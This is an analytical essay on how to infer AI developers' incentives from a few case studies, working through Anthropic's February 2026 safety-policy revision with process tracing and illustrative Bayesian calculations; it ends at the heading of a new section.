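# Inferring the incentives of unobserved AI developers from a few case studies

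## What is being inferred, and from what

An AI developer's incentives are what it stands to gain or lose, given its situation, from actions such as testing a model for another month or releasing it before a rival does. Much of the close evidence about these incentives comes from a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, whose internal decisions have partly come to light through documents, interviews, testimony and investigation. These are observed organisations, while an unobserved organisation is one that people make claims about although nobody has studied its internal decisions. Whether evidence about observed organisations can support claims about unobserved ones is a question of method that social scientists debated long before AI companies existed.

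In February 2026, for example, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially dangerous model. The next day, Axios' AI newsletter (2026) linked the change to worries about "competition reshaping incentives across the AI sector". A week later, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) quoted Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of risks from AI, who concluded that all of the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". Many readers would expect a developer that has made a similar pledge, but that nobody has studied from inside, to narrow it too.

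That expectation rests on three steps. The first, explanation, is to infer from what Anthropic did that competition caused the change. The second, generalisation, is to infer from Anthropic's case that competition causes developers in general to loosen their pledges. The third, application, is to infer from this general claim that competition has the same effect on the developer nobody has studied. The second and third steps together make up extension, which means applying a mechanism found in observed organisations to an unobserved one.

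### How each step can fail

The explanation can be wrong even if the other inferences are right. Anthropic (2026) gave its own reasons for the revision, including capability thresholds that proved hard to measure and a political climate hostile to regulation. If those reasons mostly explain the revision, it is poor evidence about competition. But competition may still be loosening pledges elsewhere, and the unstudied developer may still give in to it.

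Suppose instead that competition did influence Anthropic. The generalisation then depends on its scope, meaning the organisations and conditions it is stated to cover. "Developers loosen their pledges under competition" has no definite scope until someone specifies which developers, how close their rivals have to be, and what sort of pledge.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, generalised in this way from four cases. A case is a single unit, such as a company or one of its decisions, that a researcher studies in depth, usually to learn about a larger class. Frimpong compared public documents and press reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He concluded that competitive pressure shortened ethical review and reduced ethics staff to an advisory role, and he suggested that this pattern may be widespread in competitive AI development. One of his criteria for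 choosing a company was a documented controversy or internal dispute, so a developer in the same market whose ethics staff had quietly kept their authority had little chance of being included. He found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft but still treated it as an illustration of the risk. He acknowledged that public sources gave him no view of internal decisions, and he aimed to develop a concept rather than estimate how common the pattern is. His study gives researchers good reason to check a fifth company for the pattern, but much less reason to expect it there.

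Other writers infer a general claim from the companies' situation, without using a case. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) infers a risk of a race to the bottom from the fact that the leading labs are private companies with a reason to beat competitors and gain market share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" face a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the result, so an analyst has to establish the effects of competition in each setting.

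The application can fail even when the explanation and the generalisation are both sound. A true claim about private companies that sell models in a crowded market does not cover a government laboratory with no customers. A claim about most developers allows exceptions, and the unstudied developer may be one.

Doubts about the separate steps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader assigns a probability of 0.8 to the explanation, 0.7 to the generalisation if the explanation is right, and 0.8 to the application if both are right. The probability that the whole chain holds is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45, even though each step seemed likely. The conclusion may be likelier than that, because the unstudied developer could loosen its pledge for reasons unrelated to the chain. The forecast would then be correct despite a bad argument, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse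 the argument.

### Why behaviour does not reveal an incentive

A mechanism is the chain of actors and actions through which a cause produces an outcome. *Using Case Studies to Enhance the Quality of Explanation and Implementation* (Widner, Woolcock and Ortega Nieto, 2022) gives an example from medicine. People knew that citrus fruit reduced scurvy before they knew that vitamin C was responsible. Knowing about vitamin C let them predict whether a food that no sailor had tried would work too. In a company, the chain might run from a rival's release, through lost customers and a worried executive, to a board that approves a weaker text. Someone who knows only the first and last links cannot tell whether the middle ones exist at another company.

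Inferring the intermediate causes from an outcome is risky, and self-interest is a tempting guess. Widner and her co-authors describe case studies of cabinet offices that asked why so many heads of government let administrative trivia swamp cabinet meetings. The researchers expected that some leaders wanted this, because a working cabinet would strengthen their rivals or because they profited from the disorder. The first cases showed that part of the problem was severe under-staffing, rapid turnover and a lack of know-how. It is hard to tell from outside whether a leader gains from useless meetings or cannot organise better ones.

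This is called equifinality, meaning that the same outcome can come about through different mechanisms. Another project that Widner and colleagues describe looked at why setting managers a 100-day goal improved public services. Some managers thought that staff now understood what was expected of them, others credited a competitive spirit, and others expected an audit to follow. All three explanations fit the improvement, but they lead to different predictions about where else the goals would work, since fear of an audit can motivate people only where they believe one may come.

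The loosening of a safety pledge is open to at least four readings of this sort:

- Profit: the company expects to lose customers or investors if it waits while others release.
- Belief: its leaders have concluded that a pause by one company would make the world less safe, because less careful developers would take the lead.
- Habit: it follows the industry's best-known template and changes its text when the template changes.
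- Law: its lawyers want to promise less. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and also to comply with it, so a generous promise could become a legal burden.

The reading based on law also involves an incentive, because breaking a statute brings penalties, but this incentive differs from market pressure and applies only where the statute does. Williams and Freund give some support to the reading based on habit in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They note that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and worry that others will use its revision as an excuse to weaken their own. By July 2026 reviewers had found weakened pause commitments at four developers, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That count alone doesn't show whether all four were under pressure or one was and the other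 three imitated it. The difference affects which unobserved developers the inference can cover, because imitation would spread the change to companies that had copied the policy, while competition would spread it to any company with a close rival.

An incentive also differs from a motive and from an act, and organisations sometimes act against their incentives. Around the time Anthropic revised its pledge, it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios also reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. The refusal thus lost Anthropic business with one customer and attracted others. An observer who saw only the refusal might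 conclude that developers benefit from caution, the opposite of what they might conclude from the revised pledge alone.

### The developers and their pledges

Few companies work at the frontier, on the most capable general-purpose models. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, names the largest developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, better known as xAI. Close knowledge of two of these five companies covers a substantial part of the group. But claims about "AI developers" usually include other companies too, and the more companies a claim includes, the smaller the share that anyone has examined.

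Most of these pledges are part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or delays. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer promises to protect a model better against theft and control its use more tightly as it approaches the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research non-profit that introduced the idea of such frameworks, compared the twelve that existed in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development.

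Many of the frameworks go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments secured at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level. Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and Minimax joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what the twenty signatories have published, and the record as of December 2025 is below.

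| Published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| A narrower document | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

This record complicates the forecast that an unstudied developer "would do the same" as Anthropic. Mistral had no framework to weaken, and Amazon's contained no promise to halt development. For such companies, a researcher has to identify the equivalent act, perhaps a shorter test or a framework that is never published, and then show that the same mechanism would produce it.

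### Who remains unobserved

Organisations go unstudied for different reasons, and the reason affects how much we can infer about them from an observed company. A secretive company may operate under the same laws as OpenAI or Anthropic, have the same investors and customers, and differ mainly in how little it discloses. Findings about those two are then comparatively easy to extend to it, although a company that publishes little may also have fewer public promises to keep and fewer outsiders checking whether it keeps them.

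A foreign company may disclose a good deal and still operate under different laws and sources of funding. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments alongside its American rivals, but that does not establish that its situation is the same as theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that governments increasingly treat AI development as economically and strategically important, so some of the pressure on a company may come from its government.

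A state AI project may have no market share to lose but still compete with a rival state. Its staff may answer to officials who can keep both its failures and its safeguards secret.

Future entrants have made no decisions to study. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic used in training, will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. One company can make many models, so the projection does not show how many new developers to expect. But it suggests that the present five are an uncertain guide to who will be building such systems in a few years.

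Governments cannot wait until researchers have studied all of these organisations. The duties in Senate Bill 53 apply to any "large frontier developer", including one founded after the bill passed, so its drafters had to make assumptions about how such companies would respond. According to Williams and Freund, legislation in California, New York and the European Union has already built on the early companies' frameworks, so the rules for companies that nobody has studied are based partly on the practices of those early companies. Studies also go out of date as companies revise their policies. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.0 in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

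Scholars disagree about how well a few cases can support such decisions. Sceptics about small samples hold that one cannot generalise from a few cases, because they do not show how common a mechanism is. Those who trust mechanisms reply that one well-understood case can be enough if the conditions that made the mechanism work are also present in the new organisation. Another view, rooted in economics, is that competition rewards some conduct and punishes other conduct so reliably that an outsider can work out a company's incentives without looking inside. Interpretive researchers answer that people in different organisations interpret the same pressure differently, so one has to understand each organisation from inside before predicting what it will do.

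## How an explanation is found and tested within one organisation

If an explanation of one company's behaviour is wrong, extending it to other companies repeats the mistake. Researchers usually reach an explanation in two stages: they think of hypotheses that would account for what happened, then look for evidence that should differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Anthropic's revision of its pledge in February 2026 suits both stages because the company published the old policy, the new one and its reasons for the change, and the employee who led the rewriting published his own account.

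### From a surprising fact to a hypothesis

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the first stage abduction, meaning reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. He described it in three steps in lectures at Harvard in 1903. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis, A, were true, C would be a matter of course. The observer therefore has some reason to suspect that A is true.

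It is surprising that Anthropic, a company known for caution, withdrew a promise it had made in 2023. The withdrawal would be unsurprising if rivals had come so close that Anthropic would lose its place at the frontier by pausing. Under Peirce's schema, this is only a reason to suspect that competition caused the withdrawal. A change in the law or a quarrel on the board could also explain it, so treating the fit between competition and the withdrawal as proof would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

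Surprise also depends on what the observer expected. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he speaks for himself rather than the company, he writes that he always saw the original as a first version to improve on. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where the post also appeared, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Someone with the commenter's expectations asks why Anthropic broke its word, whereas Karnofsky complains that the change took so long.

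The sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Iddo Tavory based a research method, abductive analysis, on this dependence on expectations. In *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research* (2012), they argue that researchers notice surprising facts only by comparison with theories they already know, so they should learn many theories instead of trying to approach the data with an empty mind. They also advise researchers to return to the same material repeatedly, treat familiar things as strange, and describe a case as an instance of several different things. For example, a researcher who describes Anthropic's revision as a broken promise would look for what tempted the company to break it. If the researcher describes it as the second draft of an untried rule, they would look for defects in the first draft, and if they describe it as a move in a negotiation with the government, they would look for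 what the government wanted.

Abduction only supplies candidate explanations. Inference to the best explanation, a term the philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965, means accepting the candidate that would explain the evidence best. Peter Lipton's standard book on the subject, *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), points out that most explanations address a contrast, or why one thing happened rather than another. For example, explaining why Anthropic revised the policy in 2026 rather than in 2024 requires a cause that had changed in the meantime. Anthropic had strong rivals in 2024 too, so their presence alone can't explain the timing. Explaining why it gave up the promise to pause rather than just rewriting the tests requires a cause that bears on pausing. The same hypothesis may explain one of these contrasts well and the other badly.

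### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, raised the best-known objection to this form of inference in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He argued that comparing hypotheses shows at most which of them is best, and that believing the best one requires assuming that the true explanation was probably among those compared. If nobody thought of the true explanation, the hypothesis chosen is only "the best of a bad lot".

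Studies of companies are vulnerable to this objection because outsiders tend to consider the explanations that the press and the company have already offered. SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reports a more unusual explanation from Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who attributed the change to Anthropic's confidence in its product. Anthropic may also have changed its policy partly because it had hired someone who disagreed with it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky, who advocated the new approach, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

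Lipton replied to van Fraassen that ranking hypotheses reliably takes a good deal of true background knowledge. Scientists got that knowledge by choosing among earlier sets of hypotheses, so those sets must often have contained the truth. If van Fraassen grants that scientists rank well, Lipton argued, he can't also hold that the sets they rank usually leave out the truth. The reply is more convincing for chemistry than for corporate decisions, because nobody has a tested theory of how boards trade safety against revenue.

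Other replies partly concede the objection. A researcher can require that the best hypothesis also be good by an absolute standard, and suspend judgement when all of them explain the facts badly. Or the researcher can claim only that one hypothesis is better than the others considered. The researcher can also add "something else" to the list, which guarantees that the list contains the truth, but nobody can work out what evidence to expect if "something else" is true. In practice the most useful response is to keep searching for candidates, as Timmermans and Tavory advise, and to treat the result as provisional.

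### What Anthropic changed

The old text was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Williams and Freund summarise the pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic had detailed ASL-3, which protects against misuse and theft by non-state attackers. It left ASL-4 for a later update, although it expected to need that level for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also called its safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

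Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

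- Anthropic is ahead: it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Competitors are careful: Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their reduction of risk.

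Anthropic no longer promises to delay when close rivals have weak safeguards, but it has taken on new duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of what it describes as public goals, not hard commitments.

In an announcement under the same title, Anthropic explained why its thresholds were hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also gave as reasons the political climate and the difficulty of meeting the higher levels' requirements without help. It cited a report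 by the research organisation RAND, which found the strongest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

The revision coincided with Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department over surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 15 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted four leading developers to let it use their AI for "all lawful purposes", and that it had already spent months in difficult negotiations with Anthropic. In the week of the revision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to give way or risk losing a US$200 million contract. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN story carried by the Canadian broadcaster CP24, gives two dates for the revision, the day Hegseth and Amodei met and the day after.

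### Rival explanations and the traces they would leave

Process tracing is the second stage of the work. It tests rival explanations of one case against evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. The researcher writes down each explanation as a chain of steps, works out what each step would probably leave behind if it had happened, searches for those traces, and asks of each one how well the rival explanations would account for it. Four explanations of Anthropic's revision deserve this treatment:

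- Competition: a pause by Anthropic alone would have let its rivals get ahead.
- Unworkable thresholds: Anthropic could not tell when a model had crossed a line, or could not build the safeguards that crossing it would require.
- Absence of regulation: no law was going to bind all developers, so a promise written in the hope of such a law had lost its purpose.
- Government pressure: Anthropic loosened the policy to placate the Pentagon.

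These explanations can be true together. Sherry Zaks, a political scientist, warned in *Relationships Among Rivals* (2017) that researchers often treat hypotheses as mutually exclusive when they are compatible or even parts of one explanation. For example, a company that worries about rivals has more reason to worry if no regulator will restrain those rivals. So it helps to ask, for each cause, whether Anthropic would have made the change at that time and in that form without it.

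The competition explanation has four steps: capable rivals are close behind, Anthropic's leaders expect a lone pause to benefit them, this expectation guides the drafters, and the board approves the drafters' text. Karnofsky gives evidence for the early steps, writing that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark CP24 reprinted. The new text reflects the drafters' concern by making delay depend on where competitors stand. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The published documents don't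 record what the directors discussed, so this last step can't be seen from outside.

### Four tests

Finding a trace that an explanation predicts isn't enough to establish it, because a rival explanation may predict the same trace. In his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four kinds, according to whether a hypothesis predicts it with certainty and whether other hypotheses predict it too. In *Mixing Methods* (2015), Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs restated the distinction using two probabilities, that of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and that of the evidence if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The figures below are illustrative.

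| Test | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if the evidence turns up | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.05 |

A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. A true hypothesis almost always passes a hoop test, so failing one counts strongly against a hypothesis, but many false hypotheses also pass. Smoking-gun evidence is rare even when the hypothesis is true and almost never appears when it is false, so finding it strongly supports the hypothesis, while not finding it counts only slightly against it. A doubly decisive test settles whether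 the hypothesis is true, regardless of the result.

If unworkable thresholds explain why Anthropic dropped the pledge, the company must have had trouble with them beforehand. This is a hoop test, and the explanation passes it. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk was low, and that more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. This evidence supports the explanation only a little, because the science of testing models was immature and Anthropic would probably have had the same trouble whatever caused the revision.

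Ambiguity also fails to explain why the promise became weaker. Under the old rule, doubt about a threshold led to stronger safeguards. Doubt leads to a weaker promise only if Anthropic also could not build the next set of safeguards in time, as Karnofsky argues. The company's leaders thought they might need to protect models against state-backed thieves within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. He thought such a pause was a bad idea unless the rest of the industry behaved similarly, so the explanation from thresholds now includes part of the explanation from competition.

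The conditions about competitors are close to smoking-gun evidence that competition influenced the policy. A company that only wanted clearer tests would have little reason to make delay depend on whether it had a significant lead. Many companies under competitive pressure would omit such a clause, so its absence would have been weak evidence against competition. The evidence is somewhat weaker because Karnofsky describes this part of the policy as a signal of intentions, with small benefits and small drawbacks. Even without that description, the conditions would show only that the drafters were thinking about rivals. They may have been worried about Anthropic's income, or about less careful companies setting the pace.

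The government pressure hypothesis must also pass a hoop test. If Anthropic loosened the policy to placate the Pentagon, the new text should contain something the Pentagon wanted. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the new text contains no concession on either. Two days after the revision, Amodei again refused both demands in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) (the administration's name for the Defense Department). A weaker version of the hypothesis remains possible, in which Anthropic loosened an unrelated policy as a sign of goodwill while holding firm on the contract. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) dates the letter confirming the Pentagon's formal designation of the company as a supply chain risk to 4 March, after the revision, so the designation cannot have caused the revision,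 though the threat of it could have.

The timing is weak evidence that the ultimatum caused the policy change. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the two because they fell on the same day. But a nineteen-page policy that needs the board's approval takes longer than an afternoon to prepare, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February 2025. If he is right, the ultimatum did not start the rewriting, though it could still have affected the date of publication.

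Anthropic, in its announcement, and Karnofsky, in his post, agree that the absence of regulation mattered, but Karnofsky denies that it was a recent trigger. He considers it old news that strong regulation was unlikely. The absence of regulation is therefore a poor explanation of why Anthropic acted in 2026, but a better one of why a pause by one company looked pointless. California's Senate Bill 53 existed by then, but Karnofsky saw nothing close to a law that would require a pause.

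None of the public evidence is doubly decisive. A board paper might be, if it showed that the directors had rejected the new policy until a rival's release changed their minds. Missing evidence is informative only to the extent that a search would have found it, and nobody outside the company has been able to look for such a paper. Its absence from the public record therefore hardly counts against competition as the explanation.

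### Combining the clues

Bayes' rule gives a way to add up evidence of different strengths. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If a researcher thinks two explanations are equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. Evidence that is three times as probable under the first explanation as under the second changes the odds to 3 to 1, which gives the first a probability of 0.75. The researcher then multiplies the new odds by the corresponding ratio for the next piece of evidence.

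In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, worked out how to use Bayes' rule on documents and interviews. They ask the researcher to state rival hypotheses that exclude one another, imagine living in the world each describes, and judge how surprising each clue would be there. They tried the method on a study of how Chile came to abolish a tax break for wealthy investors in 2005. They also suggest expressing ratios in decibels, so that researchers can add them instead of multiplying. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 3 is a little under 5.

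Applying this to Anthropic first requires hypotheses that exclude one another. One could be that the drafters dropped the pledge chiefly because a lone pause would benefit rivals. The other could be that they dropped it chiefly because the thresholds and safeguards were unworkable, and would have done so even without close rivals. The new policy contains two clues. In the introduction, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", meaning that the overall risk depends on what many developers do, and in an appendix it makes delay conditional on its competitors. Suppose the introduction's wording has a probability of 0.8 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.4 if the second is, a ratio of 2. Suppose the appendix, considered alone, has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of 3. Multiplying even odds by both ratios gives odds of 6 to 1 for the first hypothesis, or a probability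 of about 86 per cent.

That multiplication is a mistake, because the same people wrote both passages. Once they had described the change as a collective action problem, it was natural to add an appendix on competitors, whatever their real reason. The ratio for the appendix therefore has to use its probability given the introduction. If that probability is 0.7 under competition and 0.5 under unworkable thresholds, the appendix contributes a ratio of 1.4 instead of 3. The odds in favour of competition are then 2.8 to 1, a probability of about 74 per cent. If the appendix would have followed from the introduction under either explanation, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 67 per cent.

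The error grows with the number of documents. Anthropic's announcement repeats the policy's argument, and Karnofsky, who led the drafting, makes a related argument in his post. Someone who counted each of these as an independent clue with a ratio of 2 would raise the odds from 6:1 to 24:1, or 96 per cent, even though all the documents come from one small group of colleagues. Press reports can mislead in the same way. CP24's article and Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* both open with the claim that Anthropic acted "in response to competition", but they are copies of one CNN story, so a reader who has seen one learns nothing from the other.

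### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A company's explanation of its own conduct is often the most detailed evidence available, but its value depends on whether the company would have explained itself differently if the truth had been different. Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* reports that Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that the revision had nothing to do with the Pentagon. A company would almost certainly say this if it were true, and would probably also say it if it had yielded to pressure, since admitting that would invite more pressure and embarrass its staff. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the denial should barely change a reader's estimate of whether the Pentagon influenced the revision.

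The same difficulty affects the two versions of the competition hypothesis. Executives who believed that a lone pause would make the world less safe would publish that argument, but so would executives who mainly feared losing customers, because it is the most presentable reason to give. The published argument therefore does little to show whether concern for safety or revenue motivates them, although the two motives lead to different predictions about what Anthropic would do if caution became profitable.

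Statements against the speaker's own interest carry more weight, because people seldom make them without reason. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", and that he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He adds that he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A company defending its record would be unlikely to volunteer this, so it is good evidence that the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's assessments of risk. It also shows that people were thinking about the harm to the business, though not whether that harm decided the matter. However, the admission also supports Karnofsky's argument that the old policy had to be dropped.

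Anthropic also makes an admission that limits the competition hypothesis. In the new policy, it says that the case in which a cautious developer pauses while careless ones press on "has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, Anthropic was not holding back a finished model while a rival took its customers, so competition can only have influenced it through what it expected to happen. The claim is convenient for Anthropic because it implies that the company broke no promise under pressure, but it also means the company cannot say it had no choice.

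Expensive conduct can be more informative than either kind of statement. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and he refused the Pentagon's terms with a contract at stake. Someone who thinks Anthropic always follows short-term revenue has to explain both decisions. They might answer that a reputation for principle is worth more to the company than either sum. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis so flexible that almost no conduct would count against it.

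### Are the probabilities invented?

Critics of Bayesian process tracing object that its probabilities have no empirical basis. No one has records of enough AI companies revising their policies to estimate how often a company under pressure denies it. Fairfield and Charman concede that researchers can't specify such probabilities unambiguously. They defend the exercise mainly because it trains researchers' judgement and shows the specific points on which they disagree.

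The hypothesis of government pressure is an example. Its rival is that Anthropic would have made much the same revision at about the same time without the Pentagon dispute. The two hypotheses start at even odds, and the figures are again illustrative.

| Clue | Probability if pressure was needed | Probability if it was not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The revision came in the week of the ultimatum | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3 |
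| Karnofsky says that he began pushing for it a year earlier | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic conceded neither disputed use | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic denied a connection | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The 0.04 is based on an unrelated revision that could have come out in any week of a half-year. If the clues are treated as independent for simplicity, multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 0.24 to 1, or a 19 per cent probability that the pressure was needed. If a reader distrusts Karnofsky's recollection and raises that ratio to 0.8, the probability rises to 36 per cent. If the same reader also accepts the theory of a goodwill gesture, and so sets the ratio for the refusal at 0.5, it rises to 53 per cent.

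A range from 19 to 53 per cent is too wide to report as a finding, but it shows what the disagreement is about. The denial barely matters. A dated draft of the new policy from before the Pentagon talks became difficult would help, because it would confirm or refute Karnofsky's chronology without relying on his memory. Policy documents offer some indirect support for his account. The changelog in the new policy shows that Anthropic had been making its requirements more flexible since October 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a general duty to show that models were far enough from the thresholds. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. Not all the changes loosened the policy, since Anthropic added thresholds in March 2025, but the company was adjusting demanding rules well before the ultimatum.

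In *Integrated Inferences* (2023), Humphreys and Jacobs offer a different answer to the charge that the likelihoods are invented. The researcher draws a causal model, a diagram of what may affect what, and states beliefs about how each part might respond to the part before it. The researcher then calculates the likelihood of each clue from the model and these beliefs, rather than choosing it directly. In a minimal model of Anthropic's case, close rivals may lead executives to fear a pause, and that fear may lead to a revision. Suppose the executives are one of three types: they fear a pause only if rivals are close, they fear it anyway, or they never fear it. Suppose also that the company revises only if its executives fear a pause, revises anyway, or never revises. If each type has a probability of one third and the two sets are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations.

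Observers know that rivals were close and that Anthropic revised its policy. Five of the nine combinations fit these facts, and the rivals caused the revision in only one of them, so the probability that they caused it is 20 per cent. If observers then learn that the executives feared a pause, they can rule out the combination in which the executives never feared one and the company revised anyway. Four combinations remain, and the probability rises to 25 per cent. Had the executives not feared a pause, it would have fallen to zero. Evidence of the intermediate step is therefore a hoop test in this model. Confirming that Anthropic's leaders worried about rivals supports the competition hypothesis only slightly, because they might have worried even if rivals had not been close, or revised the policy even if they had not worried.

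The model still depends on judgement, both in the diagram and in the starting probabilities of one third. Someone who thinks that companies rarely revise safety policies without a reason would give "revises anyway" a smaller share and get a higher answer. But assumptions like these are easier to criticise than a bare likelihood, and the same ones must be used for every clue. Van Fraassen's objection still applies to both methods, because they spread probability only over the possibilities that the researcher thought to include, and a cause missing from the diagram gets none.

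### What the case establishes about Anthropic

The evidence best supports a combined explanation. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not meet certain requirements, and it came to think that it might soon be unable to meet them. It also believed that pausing alone would benefit less careful rivals, which no law restrained. Unworkable requirements explain why the promise became urgent in 2026, and competition explains why Anthropic made delay conditional on other companies instead of just rewriting its tests. The long-standing lack of regulation made the competitive problem harder to solve. This explanation also fits the additions to the policy, since a company interested only in shedding burdens would be less likely to take on regular risk reports, although the reports may also have softened criticism.

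Concern about rivals almost certainly shaped the new text, since the conditions appear in the text itself. The evidence that the rewriting began a year before the ultimatum is mainly one participant's account. It remains unclear whether Anthropic's leaders cared more about the company's position or about the effect on the world, and published statements are unlikely to settle this. Pressure from the Pentagon probably did not cause the revision, but it may have affected the timing. These conclusions apply only to the February revision, and each of Anthropic's later changes would need its own explanation.

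All of this evidence is about Anthropic. The likelihood ratios compare explanations of one decision, and even if we knew for certain why Anthropic made it, we would not know how often the same causes produce the same result elsewhere. Several steps in the explanation may also be peculiar to Anthropic. It had made an unusually demanding promise, its employees took the promise seriously enough for it to become an obstacle, and it had hired a senior critic of the promise who spent a year arguing for a replacement. A developer without these features might respond to close rivals by ignoring its policy, or by never adopting one. Some observers would answer that if even Anthropic gave way, less cautious developers surely will. They would be treating Anthropic as a least-likely case, one in which a theory would be expected to fail.

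Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. He knows the field well and may be right, but his inside knowledge is of Anthropic, so he is inferring from outside what the other developers will do.

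## The view that a few cases cannot speak for the rest

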